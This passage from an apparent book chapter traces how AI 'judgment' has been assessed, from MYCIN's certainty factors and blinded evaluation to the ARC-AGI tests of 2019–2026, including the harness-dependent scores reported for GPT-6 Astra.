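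MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mainly of about 500 if-then rules, which doctors stated in English and programmers turned into code. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical rule: if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence", of strength 0.6, that it is a bacteroides.

The program applied its rules by backward chaining. It started from a goal and worked back to the facts that would settle it, much as the Logic Theorist worked back from a theorem. Part of one consultation went like this:

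1. The goal is to find out which organisms need treatment. One rule says to treat an organism if it is causing significant disease.
2. The program doesn't know whether this organism is, so that becomes a new goal. Another rule says that an organism from a normally sterile source, such as blood, probably is, provided that it is not a contaminant.
3. Contamination becomes the next goal. A third rule links it to whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to the culture.
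4. The program has no way to work this out, so it asks the doctor.

A doctor who typed "WHY" instead of answering one of MYCIN's questions saw the rule that the program was trying to apply. Each further "WHY" moved one step up the chain of goals, as it did in SHRDLU. In a sample consultation about a 55-year-old man, the program listed four possible bacteria and recommended gentamicin, which covered all four, in a dose adjusted to his weight.

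### Adding up uncertain evidence

The 0.6 in the rule about bacteroides is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Facts about the patient had certainty factors too. To apply a rule, the program multiplied the lowest factor among the rule's conditions by the factor of the rule itself. Shortliffe gives an example in *Details of the Consultation System*, using a rule with a factor of 0.8 which concludes that an organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. The conditions have factors of 1.0 for the organism's stain, 0.8 for its shape and 0.6 for its growth with oxygen. The lowest is 0.6, so the rule contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

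If two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors *X* and *Y*, the program combined them as

*X* + *Y* × (1 − *X*).

Suppose another rule also supports Enterobacteriaceae, with a factor of 0.5. The combined factor is 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. Each new piece of supporting evidence moves the factor part of the remaining way to 1, and the order of the rules does not affect the result.

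Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, explains that this formula wrongly treats all evidence as independent. If radio, television and a newspaper each report that thousands of people died at Chernobyl, and each report deserves a factor of 0.5, the formula gives 0.875 for the three together. It gives the same number even if all three reporters copied a single source, in which case the second and third reports add nothing.

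MYCIN's makers knew the formula was crude and tested how much this mattered. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the project's own book, describes an experiment in which William Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded every rule's factor to a coarser scale and ran ten meningitis cases again. When they allowed only multiples of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the treatment in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases but the treatment in only three. A single drug often works against many organisms, so the program could be quite wrong about the odds and still recommend the right drug. This supports the claim that MYCIN judged well in the performance sense, but weakens the claim that it did so by weighing the evidence correctly.

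The certainty factors also concealed judgments about how bad it would be to miss an organism. One rule gave extra weight to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns. Other organisms can infect burns too, but *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so the number combined how likely it was with the danger of missing it. A doctor had made that trade-off when writing the rule, and the program applied it to every patient with burns.

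### The blinded test

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reported the main test of the program. A physician who did not know how MYCIN handled meningitis picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own or was a reasonable alternative.

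| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty members | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

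MYCIN came first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and the test covered only ten cases. The faculty's scores show how hard it was to say what counted as good judgment. Three of the five would have qualified as evaluators, yet the evaluators rejected nearly half of what the faculty prescribed. The hospital's doctors never missed a treatable organism either, but they were less selective. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

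So when MYCIN was given a written summary of a case, it chose drugs for meningitis about as well as specialists did. But a person had already examined each patient and decided what belonged in the summary, which is a large part of medical judgment. The program also had almost no information beyond its rules. John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, once entered that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the fluid that surrounds a fetus, and the program accepted it.

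The claim is false in the learning sense, because people wrote all the rules. The program could only display a rule, not explain why it was true. Its makers found that students learned little from rules that left out the causal links between symptoms and diseases.

### Why hospitals didn't adopt it, and why a computer company adopted R1

MYCIN never advised on a patient in a ward. Its makers had planned a hospital trial, but in 1978 they stopped developing the infectious disease rules without having run one. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the project's book, gives the reasons. Doctors had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions, some about facts already on other computers in the same building. A doctor who knew the crucial fact had to wait for the right question before entering it. The program ran only on expensive research computers and covered only a few diseases. The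 doctors at Stanford's own teaching hospital, the obvious first users, didn't want help prescribing antibiotics.

It was also not enough for the program to be right, because a doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding the alternatives may be legally negligent. The project's leaders later thought they had been naive to expect a proven need and a high score to be sufficient.

R1, later called XCON, was adopted more easily. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who made fun of "wishful mnemonics") wrote it for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which began using it around 1980. Customers ordered computers as long lists of parts, which often left out a cable or included a board that didn't fit. R1 used if-then rules to complete each order and work out where every part should go. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts written for the grant-maker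 Open Philanthropy, quotes a textbook estimate that the program was saving the company $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and 500 more in development.

R1 did work that had required skilled technicians at the company, but its goal was exact. A board either fits in a cabinet or doesn't, whereas eight specialists could disagree about a prescription. R1 could only configure computers, and it could keep doing so only as long as people added rules for new products.

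### Deciding and choosing

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written ELIZA, objected to handing judgment to computers. He distinguished deciding, which is calculation, from choosing, which requires judgment. A program can decide by finding the best option if it is given the options and a way to score them. To choose, a person has to settle what matters, and Weizenbaum thought that people draw on their whole experience of life to do this. He illustrated the difference with the program SHRDLU, whose answers to repeated questions of "why" end with the user's request, whereas he wrote that a truly human act ends with "Because I chose to."

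MYCIN's handling of burns is a good example of this distinction. The program decided which drug to give, but doctors had chosen how much extra weight a deadly organism should get. A user who kept asking MYCIN "WHY" would eventually reach a rule that someone else had written.

Weizenbaum argued that a computer can't understand human problems as a person does, because it has no body or childhood and has never needed other people. Evidence could in principle count against this claim about what computers can do. He also argued that computers should not act as judges or psychotherapists even if they could do the work, because people in those situations deserve the respect and understanding of another person. No test score could refute this second claim, because it is about who ought to decide.

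His best-known conclusion combines the two kinds of claim. Since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, he wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom." The moral claim depends on the factual one, and the word "now" allows that the facts may change.

In a public debate, McCarthy asked Weizenbaum, "What do judges know that we cannot tell a computer?" McCarthy thought there was nothing. Even if he was right, that would show only that a computer could reach the same verdicts as a judge, not that a defendant ought to accept its sentence. McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book under the title "An Unreasonable Book" and complained that its moralizing was vehement but vague. He had a point, because Weizenbaum gave no clear test for which tasks demand wisdom. Choosing an antibiotic means weighing one patient's risk of side effects against the risk of death, yet many people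 would gladly leave it to a reliable program.

The same distinction applies to the history of MYCIN. The 1979 ratings were evidence about its ability, while the worry about negligence concerned who was answerable for the decision. Brian Cantwell Smith later argued that being answerable is part of judgment itself, but most people who forecast general AI have used the word to mean ability alone.

### Do experts follow rules?

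Hubert Dreyfus returned to the subject with his brother Stuart, who taught operations research at Berkeley. Their objection was entirely about ability. In a report of 1980 and the book *Mind over Machine* (1986), they argued that people use rules while they are learning a skill and leave them behind as they become experts. They described five stages, which they illustrated with driving a car:

1. A *novice* follows rules that anyone can apply, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
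2. An *advanced beginner* also responds to cues that are hard to define, such as the sound of the engine.
3. A *competent* driver picks a goal, decides which features of the situation matter for it, and feels responsible for the result.
4. A *proficient* driver coming to a bend in the rain senses at once that the car is going too fast, then thinks about whether to brake.
5. An *expert's* foot simply comes off the accelerator.

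If this is right, expert systems contain the wrong kind of knowledge. Researchers called the slow work of getting rules out of specialists "knowledge engineering", and MYCIN's developers described it as the critical bottleneck. The Dreyfus brothers thought it was so difficult because experts who have to state rules fall back on the ones that beginners learn. A program built from those rules should therefore reach competence at best.

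They also had Julio Kaplan, an international master at chess, play games at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own, although the sums must have taken up most of his conscious attention. This is good evidence that strong players don't need to reason their way to each move in words. It is weaker evidence that they use no rules, since their brains might apply rules without their noticing.

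In a later essay, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus traced the faith in rules to a long philosophical tradition that equates understanding a field with having a theory of it. They argued that everyday thinking depends on a background of common sense, which may require recognizing patterns rather than storing facts. They thought researchers had dropped a promising alternative too early. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt had built simple neural networks, called perceptrons, that learned from examples to sort patterns. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer perceptrons could not do certain tasks efficiently. Most of the field concluded that networks with more layers were hopeless too, which Minsky and Papert had suggested but not proved.

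McCarthy answered the brothers in two short notes in 1986. In one, *Reply to Dreyfus's* (McCarthy, 1986), he accepted most of their history and agreed that nobody had solved the problem of common sense, but pointed out that this did not make it unsolvable. Researchers had stated the problem in the 1950s, and formal methods for drawing conclusions that new facts can overturn, an important tool for solving it, had arrived only in the late 1970s. He also argued, as Papert had, that people observe very little of what their own brains do.

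The brothers had suggested that a child learns how liquids and solids behave by storing many typical cases, and that there may be no simpler theory to find. McCarthy doubted that this avoided theory, because calling a case "typical" already involves some generality. He thought their proposal came close to behaviorism, in which a creature learns a separate response to each stimulus, and he admitted that he hadn't had time to read their book.

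His best objection was that on the Dreyfus account people seem to learn each skill separately, so it is unclear how they could combine two unrelated facts, which is easy to do in logic. For example, Sherlock Holmes knew that the dog had not barked in the night and that the horse trainer was its master, and he inferred that the trainer had taken the horse. Nobody learns to make that inference by practicing it.

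The ratings of MYCIN also count against the brothers' prediction, at least for work that starts from a written summary. Their account fits better where experts rely on what they see and hear, which MYCIN never had to do. Later developments supported their view on the choice of method. Neural networks that learn from examples have overtaken hand-written rules almost everywhere, and language models can combine facts from unrelated sources without anyone programming a logic into them. McCarthy was right that general intelligence needs this ability, but the method he expected wasn't necessary to produce it.

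### Dates, and the reasons for them

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected computers with the intelligence of an adult human within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take longer (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). The first group was wrong, since no such machine existed in 1992. The last group's forecast, after 2022, is consistent both with the claim that general AI has now arrived and with the claim that it hasn't. The published percentages don't include the respondents' reasons or degree of confidence, so we can't determine from them which steps the respondents thought were missing.

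McCarthy did not name a date because he thought AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. In 1977 a newspaper quoted him as saying that it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. He expected this to take between five and 500 years.

In 1981 Japan's government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could converse, translate and draw on large stores of knowledge. The planners treated logical inference as the core of intelligence, so they aimed for up to a billion inferences per second, when the best machines of the time managed perhaps 100,000. The project produced parallel computers and software for programming them in logic, but none of the machines could hold an ordinary conversation. In 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone. The plan relied on the process sense of reasoning, but a machine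 that takes valid steps faster still needs a way to choose which steps are worth taking, as the makers of the Logic Theorist had known in 1956.

American companies responded by setting up a joint research group in Texas, where Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984. Lenat had noticed that expert systems were brittle, meaning they failed absurdly just outside their field, as MYCIN did with the amniotic fluid. He attributed this to a lack of common sense, and proposed that people write common sense down one statement at a time. His proposal was close to the "universal encyclopedia" that Bar-Hillel had called chimerical.

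In 1986 Lenat estimated that the work would take about 350 person-years. He expected that by the mid-1990s Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn the rest mainly by reading. By 2017 it held more than 24 million statements, which had taken over 1,000 person-years, and people were still adding to them. Companies found uses for Cyc, but it never switched to learning by reading on anything like the scale he had planned. Lenat's forecast depended on the idea that common sense is a very long list of statements, which the Dreyfus brothers denied.

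### Was the excitement about general intelligence?

Muehlhauser went back to the original sources and concluded that most of the excitement about AI in the 1980s was about narrow programs that companies could sell, although people often describe the decade as a second wave of failed promises about human-level AI. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by comparing real machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but it mostly discussed how hard even simple programs were to build, and it warned readers of the first-step fallacy. Two years later the same writer reported that expert systems had "no more special claim to 'intelligence'" than many ordinary programs. The phrase "AI winter" dates from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers, led by Drew McDermott, asked their colleagues to stop raising expectations.

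He also drew on a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI. Only three date from between 1971 and 1992, and none of the three had much to do with expert systems. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the compilers belonged to a small circle of futurists and included what was easy for them to find. They could easily have missed forecasts in Japanese planning documents or company reports. People can also be excited about general intelligence without giving a date for it.

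The Fifth Generation project and Cyc are the main evidence against Muehlhauser's finding. Both had large budgets and aimed at abilities that any general intelligence would need. But neither promised to build, by a particular year, a machine that could do everything a person can. The finding therefore holds for what companies were buying and what most researchers expected soon, but less well for the most ambitious research funded during the boom. The collapse of the expert systems market in the late 1980s is also weak evidence about forecasts of general AI, because few buyers had been promised it.

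### Forecasts from hardware

All three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 extrapolated the growth of computer power to the point where it would match the brain. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one was by the AI researcher David Waltz. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, had argued similarly from the size and cost of brains. If people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, he wrote in 1962, they could probably build one equal to a human baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for only slightly more. They could then educate it and ask it to design a better machine. He guessed 1978, at a cost of around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1970 he moved the date back 16 years to 1994, plus or minus ten years.

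Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) used more detailed figures. He estimated that the retina does the equivalent of about a billion calculations per second, and scaled this up to ten trillion for the whole brain. If the trend in prices continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

Arguments like these don't depend on what "judgment" means, because Good and Moravec didn't need to claim that any existing program judged or understood. Moravec thought that success at adult intellectual tasks was poor evidence of progress, because such tasks were much easier for computers than the seeing and moving that a one-year-old can do.

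Their argument is incomplete because a fast enough computer still needs the right program. Claude Shannon had already written in 1963 that even with as many circuit elements as the brain has neurons, nobody would know how to connect them. Moravec's hardware forecast was, if anything, too cautious. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a cluster of 1,100 Apple computers that did ten trillion calculations a second and cost about $5 million, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card was about as fast. Despite its speed, the 2003 cluster lacked common sense, just as MYCIN did.

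Computing power mattered a great deal once researchers had methods that could use it. Researchers trained the language models of the 2020s on thousands of such chips running for weeks or months. That is far more computing than Moravec's figure for the brain suggests, because he had estimated the computing needed to run a mind, and training one took more.

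## Reasoning as learning something new: the ARC-AGI tests from 2019 to 2026

By the late 2010s, few researchers still wrote a program's rules by hand, as MYCIN's makers had. Programs learned from examples, sometimes from thousands of years' worth of simulated play, and beat leading players at go and complex video games. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that these victories were hardly better evidence of intelligence than Deep Blue's. He proposed testing whether a system can work out the rule behind an unfamiliar puzzle from a few examples, which is reasoning in the learning sense. His test, now called ARC-AGI, has had three versions. AI systems did badly on each at first, but by December 2026 they had scored above 90% on all three.

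### How developers buy skill

Chollet argued that a developer who knows the task in advance can make a system as skilled at it as they like. They can build in knowledge, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or add practice. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it would find the most similar stored one and make the move stored with it. With enough stored situations, the program could win any game that offers unlimited practice, but it couldn't do anything else.

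We can infer intelligence from skill in people, because nobody is born knowing chess and anyone who can learn it could have learned many other things instead. The same inference fails for machines like Deep Blue. Chollet concluded that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn new skills across a broad range.

He therefore defined the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they didn't know in advance, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up with more skill. Without the technical detail, his formula is roughly

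intelligence = average over tasks of (skill gained × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience).

The difficulty of generalizing is high when the test differs a lot from anything the system met in practice.

Suppose two programs learn a new puzzle game and both then solve 80% of the test levels. Each began with 10 units of relevant knowledge. A practised on 10 levels and B on 1,990, and each level counts as one unit of experience. If the difficulty of generalizing is 0.5 for both, A scores 80 × 0.5 / 20 = 2, and B scores 80 × 0.5 / 2,000 = 0.02. But B has practised on so many levels that most of the test levels resemble one of them, so the difficulty should be lower for B, say 0.1. B's score then falls to 0.004, or 1/500 of A's, although both would score the same on an ordinary benchmark.

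The numbers in this example are invented. Chollet defined each quantity through the length of computer programs, which makes the theory exact, but nobody can calculate the real values for an actual system. He presented his definition as a useful guide for designing tests, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in questions and answers, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one way intelligence shows itself.

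### Coloured grids

With his first test, Chollet tried to hold the denominator of the formula constant. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one practice puzzle, the first grid has green outlines on a black background. In the second grid, the black cells fully enclosed by a green outline have turned yellow, while those inside an outline with a gap are still black.

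This puzzle requires an idea of inside and outside, but no words, numerals or cultural symbols. Chollet limited the puzzles to what some psychologists call core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and shapes that people seem to be born with. He also limited the role of experience by giving each puzzle its own rule and only a handful of examples. He wrote that the test could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence". Psychologists use "fluid intelligence" to mean the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. Chollet also expected that a program that matched people on the puzzles could learn a wide range of other tasks from a few demonstrations.

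In 2020, 913 teams entered the first public contest. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of simple hand-coded operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version, reports that the best score was still around 34% in early 2024, although developers had by then scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. In the 2024 contest, the best entry reached 55.5%. The new technique that year was test-time training, in which a program adjusts its neural network to each puzzle before answering.

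In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, an early reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It scored 75.7% on a set of unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on many of the public practice puzzles, which the rules allowed. Chollet called the result a breakthrough because the model was adapting to new tasks. But he wrote that o3 was not general intelligence, that it failed some very easy puzzles, and that it would probably score under 30% on the version of the test he was preparing.

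### A harder version, and a leak

By then Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop had set up the ARC Prize Foundation to run the contests, and in March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2. The format was the same, but many rules now had several steps or depended on symbols whose meaning the solver had to infer from the examples. People needed about five minutes per puzzle, compared with about 30 seconds in the first version. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* lists resistance to brute-force search among its design goals. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 people and kept those that at least two of them had solved within two attempts.

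Chollet's prediction about o3 was correct but too generous. The model that OpenAI released under that name in April 2025 scored about 3%. The best of 1,455 teams in that year's contest reached 24%, at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) and the foundation's review of the contest. Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, and the large commercial models improved much faster. By March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, both versions of the test were effectively saturated, meaning that top scores were too high to separate the best systems.

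Some of this improvement may have come from practice. ARC Prize sends models the puzzles as grids of digits, without explaining which colour each digit stands for. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning mentioned "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC puzzles use for those digits. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) treats this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. A company can also have a model invent new puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. In Chollet's formula, this adds experience and reduces the difficulty of generalizing, so the same score indicates less intelligence. ARC Prize believes this happened with the leading models, but it doesn't know whether the companies intended it.

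Much simpler programs can also solve some of the puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. By the end of 2026, a network with 76 million parameters, less than a five-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. Nobody would call either a general intelligence. In the first section's terms, the rate at which non-general systems succeed at a good share of the puzzles is not low.

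### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the controls, the rules or the goal, and has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning, then use this knowledge on later levels, which combine several rules. The designers also tried to ensure that learning one game wouldn't help much with the next. They considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs.

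The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs to complete it:

level score = (human actions / machine actions)².

The human number is the median number of actions among the testers who completed the level. If that is 10, a machine that takes 20 actions gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human number. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a machine can compute for any length of time between them. Scoring by actions is close to Chollet's idea of efficiency, because each action gives the player a little more experience of the game.

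ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished every level, so a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates from the published records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% a little later, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%. On 3 September 2026, less than six months after the launch, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

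### Two scores for one model

The two scores come from the same model run in different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model receives at each step and what it can remember. A game takes many turns, and at each turn the model gets the current picture, reasons about it and replies with an action. ARC Prize's standard harness discards the private reasoning after each turn, so the model keeps only the notes it wrote in its reply. The other harness, the "provider adapter", uses OpenAI's features to preserve the private reasoning between requests and to condense a long history so that it stays within the model's input limit.

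ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at six reasoning settings. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even "none". Without it, the best score was 62.7%, at the maximum setting. Keeping its earlier reasoning therefore raised Astra's scores far more than reasoning longer at each turn. Later models show the same gap. The table adds the scores Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* in December, when the foundation announced the results of that year's contests.

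| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No score reported |

OpenAI put the 99.9% in its launch announcement. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the adapter deserved the credit. The model couldn't have got that score without the adapter, but the adapter contains no strategy for the games. With the same two features switched on, the older GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, which are easier. Most of the difference between 38% and 99.9% must therefore come from the model.

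In April ARC Prize ruled that official scores would not use harnesses, because people can put their own knowledge of the games into them. It had good reason to worry about this. A team at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. In July *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported about 99% on the public games. Its harness had existing models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game. ARC Prize does not treat scores on the public games as evidence of progress toward AGI, because harness designers can study those games first.

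The adapter is different, since OpenAI uses the same features in its ordinary products, whatever the user is doing. It is also closer to the conditions of the human baseline, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. But the standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, which makes it better for comparing them, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

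The relevant score depends on what counts as the system. Astra's parameters do not change while it plays. Everything it learns about a game is in its notes and stored reasoning, so a harness that discards the reasoning discards part of what the model has learned. In the learning sense of reasoning, the system therefore has to include some kind of memory. Astra can learn these games as efficiently as people when it has the adapter, but not when it has only its notes. The 99.9% score is relevant to whether a machine with this ability exists, and the standard scores, where Fable leads, are relevant to which of the two models is better at deciding what to write down.

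### How efficient was it?

With the adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected that even a machine that solved the games would need much more exploration than a person.

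Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It described each game in its own shorthand, recording where the objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. One plan in a game with sliding parts reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, had argued for years that AI needed explicit models of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) felt vindicated and called the system impressive, but he added that nobody knew how robust the ability was and that he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

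Astra was inefficient when measured by cost. The 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, or about $340 a game averaged over the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. Chollet's formula leaves out the cost of computing, so by his standard this doesn't count against Astra. A more serious problem is that the formula includes everything a system knew or had practised before the test, whereas the action count starts when the game does. ARC Prize tries to exclude models whose makers prepared them for such games, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data. The result is therefore good evidence that Astra learns these games from very little play, but weaker evidence about how much earlier experience that ability required.

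The newest contest results raise the same question about preparation. In December 2026 four teams passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the threshold for the grand prize, which Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the two public leaderboards. It runs offline on a language model that anyone can download. On the games, it tests guesses about the rules with short series of actions and records what it has confirmed or ruled out in files, which replace the adapter's memory. It does not adjust the model to the test games while playing, but its builder had compressed, tuned and equipped the system for these contests, and credits the scores to the combination of many such choices. Although the puzzles are new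 to the machine, an ability that needs this much preparation by people is not yet the one Chollet was looking for.

### Moving the goalposts

Three times, AI systems have reached high scores on an ARC test, and each time the test's makers have said that this is not general intelligence and announced a harder test. The historian Pamela McCorduck had long ago described critics who respond to every success of AI by saying "that's not thinking". In 2019, Chollet replied that people who withdraw the word "intelligent" once a machine plays chess are correcting a mistake, because the intelligence was in the researchers who wrote the program. This is a good answer for chess but a weaker one for his own test, which he designed so that neither built-in knowledge nor practice would be enough to do well.

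ARC Prize has a better defence, because its definition of the goal has stayed the same since at least the launch of the second version. ARC Prize (2025) wrote that we will have AGI when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Each version is a sample of such tasks, so mastering one version does not show that no others remain. The paper on the third version calls the remaining gap "definitionally a moving target". On this view, passing an easy test is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient, so someone who holds it can consistently treat failure as strong evidence against general intelligence and success as weak evidence for it. ARC Prize says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". After Astra's success, it repeated that it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and noted that the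 games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

But its makers did narrow their claims about what each test would show after machines passed it. In 2019 they said the first version would measure general fluid intelligence. In 2026 ARC Prize described the success of o3 and its predecessor as the beginning of "non-zero fluid intelligence". In April 2026 it said a key reason the models fell short of AGI was their limited ability to cope with new domains. By September, a model was coping with unfamiliar games better than the median tester, and ARC Prize instead cited the simplicity of the games. These reasons may be correct, and ARC Prize did call Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization". Still, people who had relied on the April argument should have become less confident that the models fell short of AGI.

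The name ARC-AGI makes this worse. Together with a leaderboard meant to give the public a sense of how close models are to human-level general intelligence, it encourages readers to think that a high-scoring model has reached that level. Aguilera Briones points out that a test tying Chollet's definition to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class instead of general intelligence. This is again the problem of construct validity, which a new version with different puzzles reduces but does not remove.

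Low scores at launch can also mislead. The designers look for tasks that current models fail, so a new version always starts with low scores, however capable the models are at other tasks. Nobody could tell from a score below 1% in March 2026 how long the gap would last, and it lasted less than six months. Part of the gap also came from the harness, as the jump in Sol's score shows. Anyone who argued from the launch scores that general AI was decades away made the reverse of the first-step fallacy, by treating an early failure as proof that success was far off.

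ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether machines can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Whether this unfairly changes the standard for general intelligence depends on whether ordinary people can pass the test. If they find the tasks easy, the fourth version will measure the same gap between people and machines as the earlier ones. If the tasks demand invention that most people never manage, ARC Prize will have abandoned the rule that made its earlier tests fair, which was that ordinary people could solve them. Machines that fail would then lack an ability that we don't require of people when we call them generally intelligent.

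## Reasoning as following the steps: the puzzle experiments of 2025

In an ARC puzzle the solver has to discover the rule, but other puzzles state their rules in full and have a known solution method, so the hard part is carrying out many steps without a mistake. In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that leading reasoning models failed at such puzzles once the puzzles grew past a modest size. Many readers took this as proof that the models do not reason in the process sense, and some concluded that general AI was far off.

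### Why models write out their steps

A language model produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and does a fixed amount of computation for each. It can't solve a problem in one go if the problem needs more steps than fit into that computation. Writing the steps down gets around this limit because the model reads its earlier text before producing the next token, much as people use paper for long multiplication. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers, cites a proof that an idealized model can carry out a computation of any length if it can write enough intermediate tokens.

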